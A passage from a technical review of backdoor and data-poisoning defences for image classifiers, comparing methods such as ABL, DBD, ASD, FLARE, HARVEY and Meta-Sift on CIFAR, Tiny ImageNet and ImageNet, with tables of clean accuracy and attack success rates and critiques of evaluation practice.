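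A defender can also set a limit on CA loss and use the strongest setting that stays within it. This requires no knowledge of the trigger. Eggen and colleagues allowed a loss of 5% when they tested pruning, clipping and noise on finished models. Schneider and colleagues allowed 2% on ImageNet-1K and had to make Fine-Pruning gentler to stay within that limit. For fine-tuning, they found a roughly linear relation between CA loss and ASR reduction, so the choice between 2% and 5% partly determines how good a defence looks.

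The next table gives CA and ASR, in per cent, from the β sweeps of Huang and colleagues, at the largest β that keeps CA within 5 points of the undefended model.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 CA | CIFAR-10 ASR | ImageNet subset CA | ImageNet subset ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 90.47 | 1.20 | 76.88 | 16.99 |
| Blended | 89.72 | 1.51 | 77.57 | 75.79 |
| WaNet | 91.83 | 9.49 | 76.77 | 45.97 |

On CIFAR-10, the budget selects the same settings that Huang and colleagues reported. On the subset, it gives much higher ASRs than their tuned 5.81%, 8.15% and 31.43%, which came with a larger loss of accuracy, including 11 points against the blended attack. At equal CA loss, NAD's performance declines far more from small to large images than it does in the published table.

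A defender who sets an accuracy budget gives up that accuracy even if nobody has poisoned the data. The strongest setting within the budget also may not be the best one. Against BadNets on the subset, β = 6,000 had both a higher CA and a lower ASR than the 7,000 chosen under the budget, but a defender who can't measure ASR would not know that the weaker setting was safer.

The images used to measure CA must also be clean. Suppose the defender holds back part of the suspect data, and 5% of it is poisoned. The undefended model's predictions on most of the poisoned images would count as correct, because they match the attacker's labels. On the subset under BadNets, its measured accuracy would be about 0.95 × 80.2 + 0.05 × 90.5 = 80.7%. A perfect defence with the same true CA would match almost none of those labels and would score about 76.2%. Removing the backdoor would therefore appear to lower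 CA by 4.5 points, which is nearly the whole budget.

A 2-point budget is also hard to enforce on the ImageNet subset, because the test set is so small that the margin of error is about 2 points.

A defender can also tune on other attacks by planting a known trigger in a copy of the data, finding the setting that removes it, and using that setting for the real run. An evaluation can reproduce this by tuning on some attacks and testing on a different one. This takes extra training runs, and the outcome depends on which attacks the defender chooses. On the subset, tuning NAD on either BadNets or the blended attack gives β = 8,000, which leaves WaNet with an ASR of 46%. Tuning on WaNet gives β = 10,000, which brings ASR below 3% for the other two attacks but lowers CA under the blended attack to 54%, 17 points lower than at 8,000.

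*On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) warns that defences designed for one type of attack often exploit its peculiarities and generalise poorly to others. Settings tuned on one type of attack are likely to have the same problem, so the attacks used for tuning should differ in kind, for example a patch, a whole-image pattern and a warp.

*Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (2019) reconstructs possible triggers using a method with a parameter that should match the strength of the attack, which the defender doesn't know. Combining models with different values of this parameter gave a robust defence without tuning, although the combination was not always better than one well-chosen model. For robust training on large images, training several models for every defence would take a lot of compute.

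For a high-resolution evaluation, a CA budget is the most practical choice for the main table, provided the validation images are known to be clean. Tuning on other attacks is a useful second test if there is enough computing time. The full curve should accompany either, so that readers who would accept a different loss of accuracy can choose their own operating point. Abad and colleagues say that evaluators who tune settings should put the same effort into every defence. Reporting how many settings were tried for each would let readers check this.

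### FLARE's low attack success rate

Results for FLARE, a filtering method (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024), show why the defence with the lowest ASR may not be the best. FLARE first trains a network on the suspect data and records each image's most unusual activation in every feature map of every layer. It then splits the whole dataset into two clusters and discards the tighter one, since poisoned images share a trigger and should resemble one another.

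*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) compared FLARE with its own filter, which relies on a few images already verified as clean or poisoned (by default, 20 clean and two poisoned). The tests used CIFAR-10 with clean-label attacks that poisoned 1% of the data. Three of the attacks were versions of Wicked Oddities, which selects the images most useful to poison. These are the average results over ten runs, as CA / ASR in per cent.

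| Attack | No defence | SAGE | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wicked-BadNets | 94.7 / 89.7 | 94.9 / 27.2 | 55.1 / 7.0 |
| Wicked-Blended | 94.7 / 93.8 | 94.7 / 46.2 | 45.9 / 10.2 |
| Wicked-SIG | 94.5 / 93.7 | 94.0 / 34.0 | 49.4 / 7.2 |

FLARE had the lowest ASR of all the defences tested against these three attacks, but it lost 40 to 49 points of CA. SAGE kept CA almost unchanged but left ASRs of 27% to 46%, which are still dangerous. SAGE has the higher CA minus ASR against all three attacks, but FLARE would be the better choice against Wicked-Blended if a one-point reduction in ASR were worth more than about 1.4 points of CA.

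Each filter appears at only one setting. SAGE discards an image when its estimated probability of being poisoned reaches 0.5, and a lower threshold would discard more. Testing several thresholds could show whether SAGE can match FLARE's ASR while keeping more accuracy.

FLARE's own paper reports a very different effect on CA. On CIFAR-10, CA after filtering was 90–94% for every dirty-label attack. FLARE's clustering threshold may explain part of the difference. Under the label-consistent attack, FLARE discarded no clean images at the default threshold of 0.02, but 34% of them at 0.04.

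Even a loss of that size would not account for a CA of about 50%. In other experiments by Han and colleagues, a filter called EPIC discarded around 40% of CIFAR-10 and the model still reached 88%. FLARE more likely split the data along class lines and discarded several whole classes, since a model trained without half of the classes cannot exceed 50%. Han and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to discarding too much data, but their table of discarded images does not include FLARE. Accuracy for each class would show whether whole classes were discarded.

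Hou and colleagues' evidence on clean-label attacks is also weaker than it looks. Their main tests use a 10% poisoning rate, which for a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 means poisoning the entire target class. CA was about 84% both with and without FLARE, which fits this reading because it is nine tenths of the 94% that a clean model reached. FLARE's ASR of zero in that test probably means only that the filter removed the whole target class.

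Neither paper tests FLARE at 224×224. The largest images Hou and colleagues used were the 64×64 ones in Tiny ImageNet. After filtering, CA on that dataset was 66–71%, close to a clean model's 68%, and ASR was at most 0.15% for attacks with a single target class. None of those attacks was clean-label. Han and colleagues also used Tiny ImageNet, but only for an attack without a trigger, and they did not test FLARE against it.

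## Training methods tested on ImageNet subsets

*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* provides the most direct comparison on large images, testing three training methods on the same 30 ImageNet classes at 224×224 pixels. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) and the paper's own method, adaptive splitting (ASD), brought the average attack success rate (ASR) below 1% without lowering average clean accuracy (CA). Decoupled training (DBD) left one backdoor fully intact, although the paper that introduced DBD had reported an ASR of 0.16% against the same kind of attack.

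### How the methods find or contain the poison

ABL relies on how quickly a network learns poisoned images. For the first 20 of 100 passes through the data, it replaces the usual loss ℓ of each image with

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ,

where γ is a threshold, normally 0.5. While an image's loss is above γ, training lowers it as usual. Once the loss drops below γ, the sign flips and training pushes it up again. Clean images therefore hover around γ, while the loss on poisoned images falls so fast that many of them end up well below it. ABL then sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss. In the remaining passes, it lowers the loss on the other 99% and raises it on the 1%, so that the network unlearns the link between the trigger and the target class.

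If the attacker has poisoned 10% of the data, the 1% that ABL unlearns can contain at most a tenth of the poisoned images, and the network keeps training on the rest with the attacker's labels. Unlearning a few can still be enough because all the poisoned images pair the same trigger with the same class. When Li and colleagues poisoned half of CIFAR-10, ABL reduced the ASR from 100% to between 5% and 27%, depending on the attack. ABL fails if the 1% contains few poisoned images, and the network loses accuracy if the 1% contains many clean ones, because it unlearns those too.

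DBD, from Huang and colleagues, starts by hiding the labels. It makes two altered copies of each image by random cropping, colour changes and blurring, and trains the network to give the two copies similar internal representations. For copies i and j of the same image, the loss is

−log [ exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σ exp(s(i, k)/τ) ],

where s measures the similarity of two representations, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over all the other copies in the batch. Without labels, the network has no target class to connect with the trigger, so a poisoned truck should end up near other trucks.

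DBD then freezes these features and trains only the final layer for ten passes, using all the labels. A truck labelled "bird" has a high loss because its features are those of a truck. DBD keeps the labels for the half of the dataset with the lowest loss and removes them from the other half. It then trains the whole network with MixMatch, a semi-supervised method that learns from the labelled half and from the network's own predictions for the unlabelled half. DBD selects the labelled half again after every pass.

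ABL treats a low loss as a sign of poison, whereas DBD treats it as a sign of a clean image. DBD's approach depends on its frozen features not representing the trigger. If they do, the final layer can learn the trigger as easily as an ordinary network would, and DBD will treat the poisoned images as clean. Huang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by replacing the label-free features with ones from ordinary training, and the ASR rose to at least 98% for all four attacks.

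ASD also combines a labelled pool with an unlabelled one, but starts with ten trusted images of each class. During the first 60 passes, it adds ten more low-loss images per class to the labelled pool every five passes. For the next 30 passes, the labelled pool is the half of the dataset with the lowest loss, regardless of class, so ASD can leave out most of the target class if those images have high loss.

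By then, the high-loss images are either poisoned or clean but hard to classify. To separate them, ASD copies the network and trains the copy for one pass over the full dataset with all its labels. The loss on poisoned images drops sharply, because the trigger is easy to learn, while the loss on hard clean images barely changes. ASD moves the half of the dataset whose loss dropped least into the labelled pool, discards the copy and continues training the original. Without this last stage, CA on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 80%.

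The method tolerates only a few poisoned images in the trusted set. With up to three among the 100 trusted images on CIFAR-10, ASR stayed below 5% for the four attacks tested. With four, it rose to 99.9% for the blended attack and 98.9% for the label-consistent one.

*Trap and Replace* removes the backdoor without looking for the poisoned images. It divides the network into a large stem, which extracts features, and a small classification head. During training, a second head is trained to reconstruct the original image from the stem's features, and the network minimises the sum of the classification loss and a weighted reconstruction loss. The stem must keep enough detail for the reconstruction, which discourages it from reducing a truck image containing the trigger to "bird". The association between the trigger and the target class tends to form in the classification head instead. The defender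 then discards that head and trains a new one on clean images, with the stem frozen.

The size of the head affects both ASR and CA. In a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10, replacing only the last layer left ASRs above 96%, while replacing the last three lowered them to between 1% and 13%. Replacing five gave similar ASRs but lowered CA by another 3 to 11 points, because there were too few clean images to train such a large head. Without the reconstruction task, a new three-layer head left the ASR of one faint whole-image trigger at 99.99%, so the stem must have learned the backdoor.

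### ABL, DBD and ASD on the same 30 classes

The comparison in the ASD paper used a ResNet-18 and six attacks: patch (BadNets), blended, WaNet, label-consistent, input-aware (IAB) and Refool. IAB computes a different trigger for each image, and Refool adds a faint reflection of another photograph. The table gives CA / ASR in per cent.

| Attack | No defence | ASD | DBD | ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
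| BadNets | 79.5 / 99.8 | 83.3 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 0.3 | 83.1 / 0 |
| Blended | 82.5 / 99.5 | 82.5 / 0.2 | 82.3 / 100 | 82.6 / 0.7 |
| WaNet | 79.1 / 98.9 | 84.1 / 0.8 | 80.6 / 9.8 | 74.9 / 1.1 |
| IAB | 78.2 / 99.6 | 81.6 / 0.5 | 83.1 / 0 | 81.7 / 0 |
| Refool | 80.6 / 99.9 | 82.6 / 0 | 82.5 / 0.1 | 76.2 / 0.2 |
| Label-consistent | 80.1 / 42.8 | 82.2 / 0 | 81.8 / 0 | 82.8 / 0.8 |
| **Average, ImageNet subset** | 80.0 / 90.1 | 82.7 / 0.3 | 82.0 / 18.4 | 80.2 / 0.5 |
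| **Average, CIFAR-10** | 94.2 / 99.4 | 93.3 / 1.1 | 91.5 / 17.0 | 88.7 / 2.1 |

None of the three methods did clearly worse on the larger images. ABL lost 5.5 points of CA on CIFAR-10 and none on the subset. DBD's average ASR was about the same on both, but nearly all of it came from DBD's failure against IAB on CIFAR-10 and against blending on the subset. Without those two attacks, the averages would be 0.4% on CIFAR-10 and 2.0% on the subset.

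The test conditions differed between methods. The evaluators tried six values of γ for ABL and reported the best one for each attack, which requires having the trigger. They kept the settings for DBD and ASD the same throughout, but on the subset they gave ASD 300 trusted images and the other two methods none. The difference between ABL's 0.5% and ASD's 0.3% is about three test images, so ASD's clearer advantage is that it needed no tuning for each attack.

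Under both WaNet and Refool, ABL lost about 4 points of accuracy on the subset and 9 to 11 points on CIFAR-10. These losses fit the weakness in ABL's design, as the paper attributes them to clean images in the isolated 1%, which the network then unlearned.

ABL's good results on the 30 ImageNet classes do not extend to 224×224 images in general. On a second 224×224 dataset, 30 people from VGGFace2, tuned ABL had an average ASR of 50.3% across the same six attacks with a DenseNet-121, and 96.7% against blending. ASD averaged 0.5% and DBD 0.8%. All three methods kept CA close to the undefended 91.4%. Several explanations are possible, because the network and the subject matter both changed and this dataset has only 300 images per class. One is that 1% of 9,000 images is only 90, which leaves ABL little to unlearn from.

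### The conflicting results for DBD

Huang and colleagues reported 81.63% CA and 0.16% ASR for DBD against the blended attack on their ImageNet subset, while the ASD paper reported 82.3% CA and 100% ASR for DBD against the same type of attack. Both papers describe mixing random noise into the image at 10%, poisoning 5% of the data, using class 3 as the target and training a ResNet-18. Their data and training schedules differ.

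| | Huang and colleagues | ASD paper |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 38,939 | 38,859 |
| Undefended CA / ASR | 82.07 / 95.57 | 82.5 / 99.5 |
| Passes without labels | 100 | 1,000 |
| Passes training the final layer | 10 | 10 |
| Semi-supervised passes | 80 | 90 |
| CA / ASR with DBD | 81.63 / 0.16 | 82.3 / 100 |

Judging by the image counts, the two teams seem to have drawn different sets of 30 classes, in which case "class number 3" was probably a different object too. The procedures differ most in the length of the label-free stage. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 passes in a preliminary study on CIFAR-10 but cut this to 100 for their main experiments to save computing time. The ASD paper describes its 1,000-pass version as DBD with default settings.

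Longer label-free training could plausibly do harm because it gives the network more time to learn to detect noise that covers the whole image. Such noise is present in both copies of a poisoned image, so detecting it makes that image easier to tell from clean ones. But 1,000 passes are not enough on their own to cause the failure. The ASD paper used the same schedule and reported ASRs of only 0.7% against blending on both CIFAR-10 and VGGFace2. The VGGFace2 test used the same kind of noise trigger at the same resolution.

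Zhao and Wressnegger also ran DBD with 1,000 label-free passes, at a poisoning rate of 10%, and found more failures. Against the blending attack on CIFAR-10, the ASR was 99.9% with a ResNet-18 but 7.8% with a smaller network. On Tiny ImageNet, it was 100% for all six attacks. Since DBD can fail completely on 32×32 images, its failure on the ImageNet subset may not be due to image size.

In Zhao and Wressnegger's test of DBD on Tiny ImageNet under the blended attack, the half of the training set that DBD classified as clean contained 9,962 of the 10,000 poisoned images. Random selection would have let in about 5,000. The final layer had evidently learned the trigger, which gave the poisoned images the lowest losses. They suggest that clean features were too hard to learn on this dataset. The network then trained on nearly all the poisoned images with the attacker's labels, which explains why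 the backdoor survived intact.

Most likely, both published results are genuine and DBD's outcome depends on details that neither paper isolated. Neither 0.16% nor 100% is a safe estimate of what another evaluator would get. To find the cause, an evaluator could run DBD on one poisoned copy of the subset with 100 and with 1,000 label-free passes, using at least three random seeds for each, and then repeat the test on a second draw of classes. Counting the poisoned images in the trusted half before the semi-supervised stage would show whether the features had already failed. A defender can't make that count and can't detect the failure from CA, which was slightly higher in the failed run than in the successful one.

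The two papers also report different ASRs for DBD against WaNet, 0.33% in one and 9.8% in the other. The attacks may have differed here, since the ASD paper lists a noise rate of 0.2 for WaNet on the subset, whereas Huang and colleagues left out the noise mode, which had weakened their attack. WaNet's ASR without a defense was 98.9% in the ASD paper, so the noise mode either worked differently there or was not active.

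### Training time

The next table shows the time for one run on the 30-class subset, as measured on a V100 graphics card in the ASD paper. The last column gives the time for 12 runs, which covers three attacks and one attack-free condition with three runs each.

| Method | Seconds per run | Hours per run | Time for 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 3,855 | 1.1 | 13 hours |
| ASD | 27,030 | 7.5 | 3.8 days |
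| DBD | 223,100 | 62.0 | 31 days |

DBD spent 180,000 of its 223,100 seconds on the 1,000 label-free passes. With the 100 passes that its inventors, Huang and colleagues, used on ImageNet, a run would take about 17 hours and all 12 runs about eight and a half days. The published figure therefore makes DBD look almost four times as slow as the version they tested.

ABL's time covers a single value of γ. Trying all six takes 6.4 hours, almost as long as one ASD run.

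### Trap and Replace on 12 classes

*Trap and Replace* used 12 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-34 and a poisoning rate of 10%. The images were probably 224×224, but the paper's description of the dataset doesn't give their size. The defender had a clean set equal to 10% of the training data, or roughly 1,500 images if each class has the usual 1,300. That is five times as many as ASD had for 30 classes. The results are CA / ASR in per cent.

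| Attack | No defence | ABL | Trap and Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 74.2 / 99.7 | 74.1 / 3.6 | 72.6 / 0.7 |
| Blended | 74.8 / 99.2 | 70.1 / 25.1 | 67.3 / 11.3 |
| Trojan watermark | 77.3 / 100 | 72.1 / 3.3 | 70.8 / 7.5 |
| SIG | 71.7 / 86.0 | 67.0 / 7.7 | 77.3 / 5.3 |
| **Average** | 74.5 / 96.2 | 70.8 / 9.9 | 72.0 / 6.2 |

The paper reports that its method beat ABL by 1.2 points of average clean accuracy (CA). Without SIG, a clean-label attack that adds a wave pattern to the image, ABL would be ahead by 1.8 points. A test set of 12 classes with 50 validation images each would have a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so neither difference is strong evidence that one method is better.

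The stated 10% poisoning rate in the SIG row is also odd, because a clean-label attack on one of 12 equal classes can poison at most 8.3% of the data. If the attack poisoned the whole target class, the undefended network may have failed to recognise clean images of that class. Training a new head on clean images could have restored that ability, which might explain part of the 5.7-point gain in CA over the undefended model.

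Blending was the hardest attack here for both methods. It was also the hardest for ABL in Li and colleagues' tests on an ImageNet subset, where blending's ASR was 21.4% and the average over four attacks was 6.0%. They suggest that a blended trigger resembles patterns that already occur in clean photographs, which makes it harder to isolate and unlearn. The ASD paper's figure of 0.7% for ABL against blending comes from a test with half the poisoning rate and a γ chosen for that attack, so it better represents ABL's best case than its usual performance.

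### HARVEY at 64×64

HARVEY, Zhao and Wressnegger's method, deliberately trains a heavily backdoored network and uses it to find the poisoned images, without needing any trusted images. They reason that a network learns a backdoor more easily than it learns to recognise objects, so a model of the poison should be more reliable than a model of the clean data.

It begins with 20 ordinary passes and marks the half of the dataset with the lowest loss as suspicious. A new network then goes through 20 rounds of training. In each round, it learns the suspicious images for ten passes and unlearns the others for one. HARVEY scores every image in the dataset by

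C · (1 − p),

where p is the probability that this network assigns to the image's given label and C is a constant. It treats images with a score below C/2 as poisoned, which means that the network is more than 50% confident in their labels. The lowest-scoring half of these becomes the suspicious set for the next round, topped up with a few images from any class that would otherwise be missing. The network gradually becomes an expert on the trigger and forgets most of what it knew about objects.

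By the end, many clean images of the target class also have low scores, because the network has learned to predict that class. HARVEY recovers some of them using the first-round network, which still distinguishes clean from poisoned images within the class. It then trains a new network normally on all the images it has classified as clean.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, HARVEY's ASR was at most 1.2% for the six attacks tested, and CA was 93–94%, about the same as without a defence. The averages on Tiny ImageNet with a ResNet-34 were as follows.

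| Method | CA | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 57.0% | 99.9% |
| ABL | 47.2% | 17.0% |
| DBD | 51.4% | 100% |
| HARVEY | 57.1% | 0.1% |

Zhao and Wressnegger also ran HARVEY on clean data. Clean accuracy fell from 93.9% to 93.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.4% to 57.8% on Tiny ImageNet, so a defender would lose little accuracy by using HARVEY when there is no attack.

HARVEY's ASR of zero against the label-consistent attack on Tiny ImageNet may mean only that the final network could no longer predict the target class, as in FLARE's clean-label test on CIFAR-10. The attack poisoned all 500 images of that class, and HARVEY removed 99% of them, leaving about five to learn from. Losing one class out of 200 would lower CA by at most half a point, so CA would barely reflect the loss.

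HARVEY may also discard clean images that are unusually easy to learn. Zhao and Wressnegger tested this with an adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 that filled part of the dataset with copies of a single clean image. The ASR stayed below 3%, but CA fell to 88–92%, partly because the copies had replaced useful images.

These tests use images no larger than 64×64 pixels and exclude ASD because it needs trusted images. A test at 224×224 would take fairly little compute. On Tiny ImageNet, HARVEY took 1.8 times as long as ordinary training, and at that ratio a run on the 30-class subset would take about two hours.

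### Why defended models beat the undefended baseline

On the 30-class subset, ASD's CA was never below the undefended model's under any of the six attacks and was 2.7 points higher on average. DBD gained 2.0 points. On CIFAR-10, ASD lost 0.9 points and DBD lost 2.7. With 1,500 test images, a single gain of 2 or 3 points could be luck, but luck is unlikely to explain all of ASD's improvement because the results were consistent across attacks.

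Removing the poison may help, since the undefended model trains on about 1,900 wrongly labelled images under most of the attacks. But this can't be the whole explanation, because ASD gained 2.1 points even under the label-consistent attack, which leaves all labels correct. DBD's CA was also just as high in the run where the backdoor survived as in its other runs.

Longer training is another possible explanation for the gains over the undefended model. That model trained for 90 passes, which would take about as long as an ABL run, so ASD had roughly seven times as much computing time as this baseline and DBD nearly sixty times as much. But ABL trained for only five extra passes, on its small isolated set, and still beat the baseline by 2.7 to 3.6 points for three of the six attacks. Choosing the best of six runs may have contributed to those gains.

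The evidence for data augmentation is stronger. Li and colleagues trained their undefended models without it, because it weakens the attacks, but gave the defended ones random crops, flips and blanked-out squares. On their ImageNet subset, ABL's average CA under attack was 86.9%, compared with 85.5% for the undefended models. At least part of that gain may come from augmentation rather than from removing a backdoor. The ASD paper reports using Li and colleagues' ABL settings except where it states otherwise, so its ABL runs may have had a similar advantage.

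MixMatch, which both DBD and ASD use, also augments the data by blending pairs of images and their labels. The ASD paper includes a test of a related technique, CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. On CIFAR-10, CutMix raised average CA from 94.2% to 95.4% but left average ASR at 83.4%. Augmentation can therefore raise CA above the baseline even when most attacks still succeed.

There is less evidence that semi-supervised learning itself explains the CA gains. When Zhao and Wressnegger replaced HARVEY's ordinary final training with MixMatch on CIFAR-10, CA changed by between −1.1 and +0.8 points, depending on the attack. The effect could be larger on the ImageNet subset, which has a quarter as many images per class. With ordinary final training, HARVEY's CA on Tiny ImageNet stayed within a point of the baseline for every attack, as expected if the gains elsewhere came from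 the training recipe.

A control run could settle the question by training an undefended model with ASD's full recipe, including the same number of weight updates, augmentation and MixMatch loss, but choosing the labelled half of the data at random in each pass instead of by loss. If this model also reached a CA of about 83% with its backdoor intact, the recipe would explain the gain, whereas if it stayed near 80%, ASD's selection of images would explain it. Repeating the control on clean data would show how much the poison reduces accuracy.

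The answer affects how much these defences appear to reduce accuracy. If the better recipe alone raised an undefended model's accuracy to 85%, ASD's apparent gain of 2.7 points would become a loss of 2.3 points.

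## Results on the full ImageNet-1K

Abad and colleagues report results for ten defences on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. Only Meta-Sift combined high clean accuracy (CA) with a low attack success rate (ASR). Its CA on CIFAR-100 was only about 12%. The difference may come from the networks' starting weights, because a network already trained on clean ImageNet photographs needs little help to score well.

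### Sixteen defences and five attacks

Abad and colleagues tested 16 defences with public code: two that clean the data before training, six that act during training and eight that are applied after training. They used four networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and the Vision Transformer ViT-B/16) and three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K). The attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor and the clean-label attack Narcissus, with poisoning rates of 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. Every defence ran with the default settings in its authors' code.

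The 2,798 completed runs averaged about an hour and a half each. Including failed attempts and preparation, the study used up a year's allowance for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer.

Narcissus, like AdvDoor, never worked on ImageNet-1K, with an ASR below 2% on every network even without a defence. The findings therefore come from the other three attacks, whose average CA / ASR without a defence, in per cent, was as follows:

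| Attack | ResNet-18 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 65.2 / 79.7 | 68.4 / 83.3 | 70.5 / 79.8 | 81.0 / 79.9 |
| Blended | 64.1 / 84.7 | 67.5 / 87.2 | 69.4 / 89.8 | 82.3 / 90.8 |
| WaNet | 63.8 / 49.0 | 67.6 / 49.1 | 69.1 / 68.1 | 82.1 / 47.9 |

WaNet worked on only about half of the triggered images for three of the networks, so an ASR of 48% after a defence may mean that the defence did nothing.

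### Results by defence

The next table gives percentages averaged over networks and attacks. The ranges cover the four poisoning rates above zero. The first row gives the average of the undefended results.

| Defence | Acts | CA, no attack | CA under attack | ASR under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 69.4 | 70.9 | 74.1 |
| Meta-Sift | before training | 70.9 | 70.8–71.1 | 0.1–1.4 |
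| BaDExpert | after training | 78.7 | 76.7–76.9 | 57.3–69.0 |
| CBD | during training | 31.2 | 30.0–32.7 | 1.3–58.9 |
| Scale-Up | after training | 20.2 | 17.1–19.6 | 78.9–99.7 |
| Spectral Signatures | during training | 0.1 | 14.0–16.0 | 83.5–97.7 |
| Trap and Replace | during training | 14.7 | 12.4–14.6 | 1.6–11.7 |
| I-BAU | after training | 1.2 | 1.0–2.1 | 0.1–4.4 |
| ABL | during training | 69.7 | 0.1–0.2 | 0–100 |
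| NAD | after training | 0.1 | 0.1 | 42.9–50.0 |
| Reback | during training | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50.0–57.1 |

Meta-Sift's CA ranged from roughly 66% to 80% depending on the network. Abad and colleagues report that its ASR was at most 1%. This is true of their averages for each network, but at a poisoning rate of 20% the ASR was 1.4%.

BaDExpert preserved accuracy but left the backdoor working. Scale-Up, which looks for triggered images when the model is in use, and Spectral Signatures, which discards training images with unusual internal representations, did badly on both clean accuracy and attack success rate. Trap and Replace weakened the backdoor but reduced the network's accuracy by about four fifths. I-BAU, which tries to remove the trigger's effect from a trained network, left almost no accuracy. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), neural attention distillation (NAD) and Reback produced collapsed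 models.

Three more defences, Incompatibility Clustering, AIBD and PDB, did not finish within ten hours. Abad and colleagues attribute this to clustering and repeated optimisation, which scale poorly with dataset size. A method that compares every pair of images, for example, makes about 650 times as many comparisons on ImageNet-1K as on CIFAR-100. Some runs of other defences also hit the time limits or ran out of memory. The remaining three of the 16 defences, Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN, detect backdoored models, and the study reports detection results only for the smaller datasets.

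Some runs appear to be missing from the averages. If each collapsed model has an ASR of either 0 or 100%, NAD's 42.9% at the lowest poisoning rate corresponds to three runs out of seven, and Reback's 57.1% to four out of seven. Three attacks on four networks should give 12 runs, so five are probably missing in each case. Missing runs may also explain why BaDExpert's average CA is higher than that of the undefended networks, for instance if the missing runs were on the less accurate networks.

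ABL's CA was 69.7% on clean data but 0.2% when 0.5% of the images were poisoned. Poison alone can't explain this, since undefended networks kept their accuracy. Perhaps ABL's unlearning stage ran in full only when there was an attack. That stage raises the loss on the isolated 1% of images, and the loss has no upper limit. On ImageNet-1K, 1% is about 12,800 images, compared with 500 on CIFAR-100, so the same number of passes makes about 26 times as many updates. That could be enough to destroy the network's accuracy. If so, the 69.7% is a poor guide to how much accuracy a defender with clean data would lose by using ABL.

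### How Meta-Sift selects images

Meta-Sift selects a small set of training images that are very likely to be clean. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, designed it for defences that need trusted images, after finding that a few poisoned images among them can make such a defence fail. On traffic signs, eight poisoned images among 1,000 trusted ones raised the ASR after I-BAU from 12.6% to 81.8%. One poisoned image among 100 cut the detection rate of a poisoned-image detector from 99.95% to 3.11%.

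Checking images by hand is not a safe alternative. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 professional labellers to inspect sets of CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of them poisoned. The labellers missed about 11% of the poisoned images in dirty-label backdoor attacks, but more than 86% in attacks that left the labels correct, which is hardly better than random guessing.

Meta-Sift relies on the fact that a network trained only on clean images has a high loss on poisoned ones, because it has learned neither the trigger nor the wrong labels. It therefore looks for a way to split the data so that a network trained on one part has the highest possible loss on the other. Trying every split is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each image a weight between 0 and 1. Let Lᵢ be the loss on image i, and let S be a small network that turns this loss into a weight. The classifier trains to minimise

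Σ S(Lᵢ) · Lᵢ,

while S trains to maximise

Σ (1 − S(Lᵢ)) · Lᵢ.

The classifier therefore learns mainly from high-weight images, and S learns to give low weights to the images the classifier gets wrong.

Training takes two passes through the data. In the first, every image has a weight of 1. In the second, Meta-Sift makes a trial update of the classifier for each batch, uses the resulting losses to update S, and then updates the classifier properly with the new image weights. It trains five pairs of S and the classifier from different random seeds. Each pair scores a copy of the dataset altered by random crops, rotations, flips and blurring. Meta-Sift averages the five scores and keeps the same number of top-scoring images from each class.

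Zeng and colleagues tested the method on three random sets of ten ImageNet-1K classes, not on all 1,000 classes at once. They selected 1,000 images from each set, and none of the selected images were poisoned under any of the nine attacks they compared. Each selection took about ten minutes on their hardware. At that speed, covering all 1,000 classes in groups of ten would take about 17 hours.

The method uses a lot of memory. It reliably selects only about 5% of a dataset, which Zeng and colleagues consider too few images to train a good model on directly. They also assume that fewer than half of the images in each class are poisoned.

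### The opposite result on CIFAR-100

On CIFAR-100, NAD was one of the best defences, with a CA of 62–65% and an ASR of 21–33% under attack. Meta-Sift had the second-lowest CA. The next table shows Meta-Sift's average CA / ASR (in per cent) on the two datasets, along with the poisoned share of the target class when the attacker relabels images from other classes.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned share of target class, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | Poisoned share of target class, ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-1K |
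|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12.6 / 0.4 | 0 | 70.9 / 0.1 |
| 0.5% | 33% | 12.6 / 8.3 | 83% | 71.0 / 0.1 |
| 1% | 50% | 12.3 / 22.7 | 91% | 70.8 / 0.2 |
| 5% | 83% | 12.2 / 47.5 | 98% | 71.1 / 0.5 |
| 20% | 95% | 9.1 / 68.3 | 99.5% | 70.8 / 1.4 |

Accuracy on CIFAR-100 is low because the network starts from random weights and trains on a few per cent of the images, which would make it inaccurate even without poison. ASR rises as poisoned images take over the target class, because Meta-Sift's assumption then fails and more poisoned images enter the selection.

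The ImageNet-1K results don't fit this account. Poisoned images outnumbered clean ones in the target class at every rate above zero, yet the backdoor almost disappeared. Clean accuracy was also very close to the undefended average of 70.9%, which a model trained on a small selection of images should not match.

Meta-Sift produces a list of images, not a classifier, and Abad and colleagues do not explain how they trained the final networks on that list or whether any started from pretrained weights. Several of their figures suggest that at least the Vision Transformer did. Without a defence, it reached about 82% on ImageNet-1K, while a Vision Transformer that Lin and colleagues trained for 90 passes reached only 61–62%. On CIFAR-100 it reached 91%, at least 12 points above the other three networks, although Vision Transformers usually do poorly when they learn from only 50,000 images.

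The time limits support the same conclusion. At the speed measured for ABL on the 30-class ImageNet subset, a run on ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-18 would take about 35 hours on a V100 graphics card, and a ViT-B/16 needs roughly ten times as much computation per image. Newer cards are several times faster, so the time limits are not proof. The accuracy figures for ResNet-18 are ambiguous. Its undefended CA of 64–65% is below the 69.7% that Lin and colleagues got with the same architecture on clean data, so it may have been trained briefly from random weights or lost accuracy during fine-tuning.

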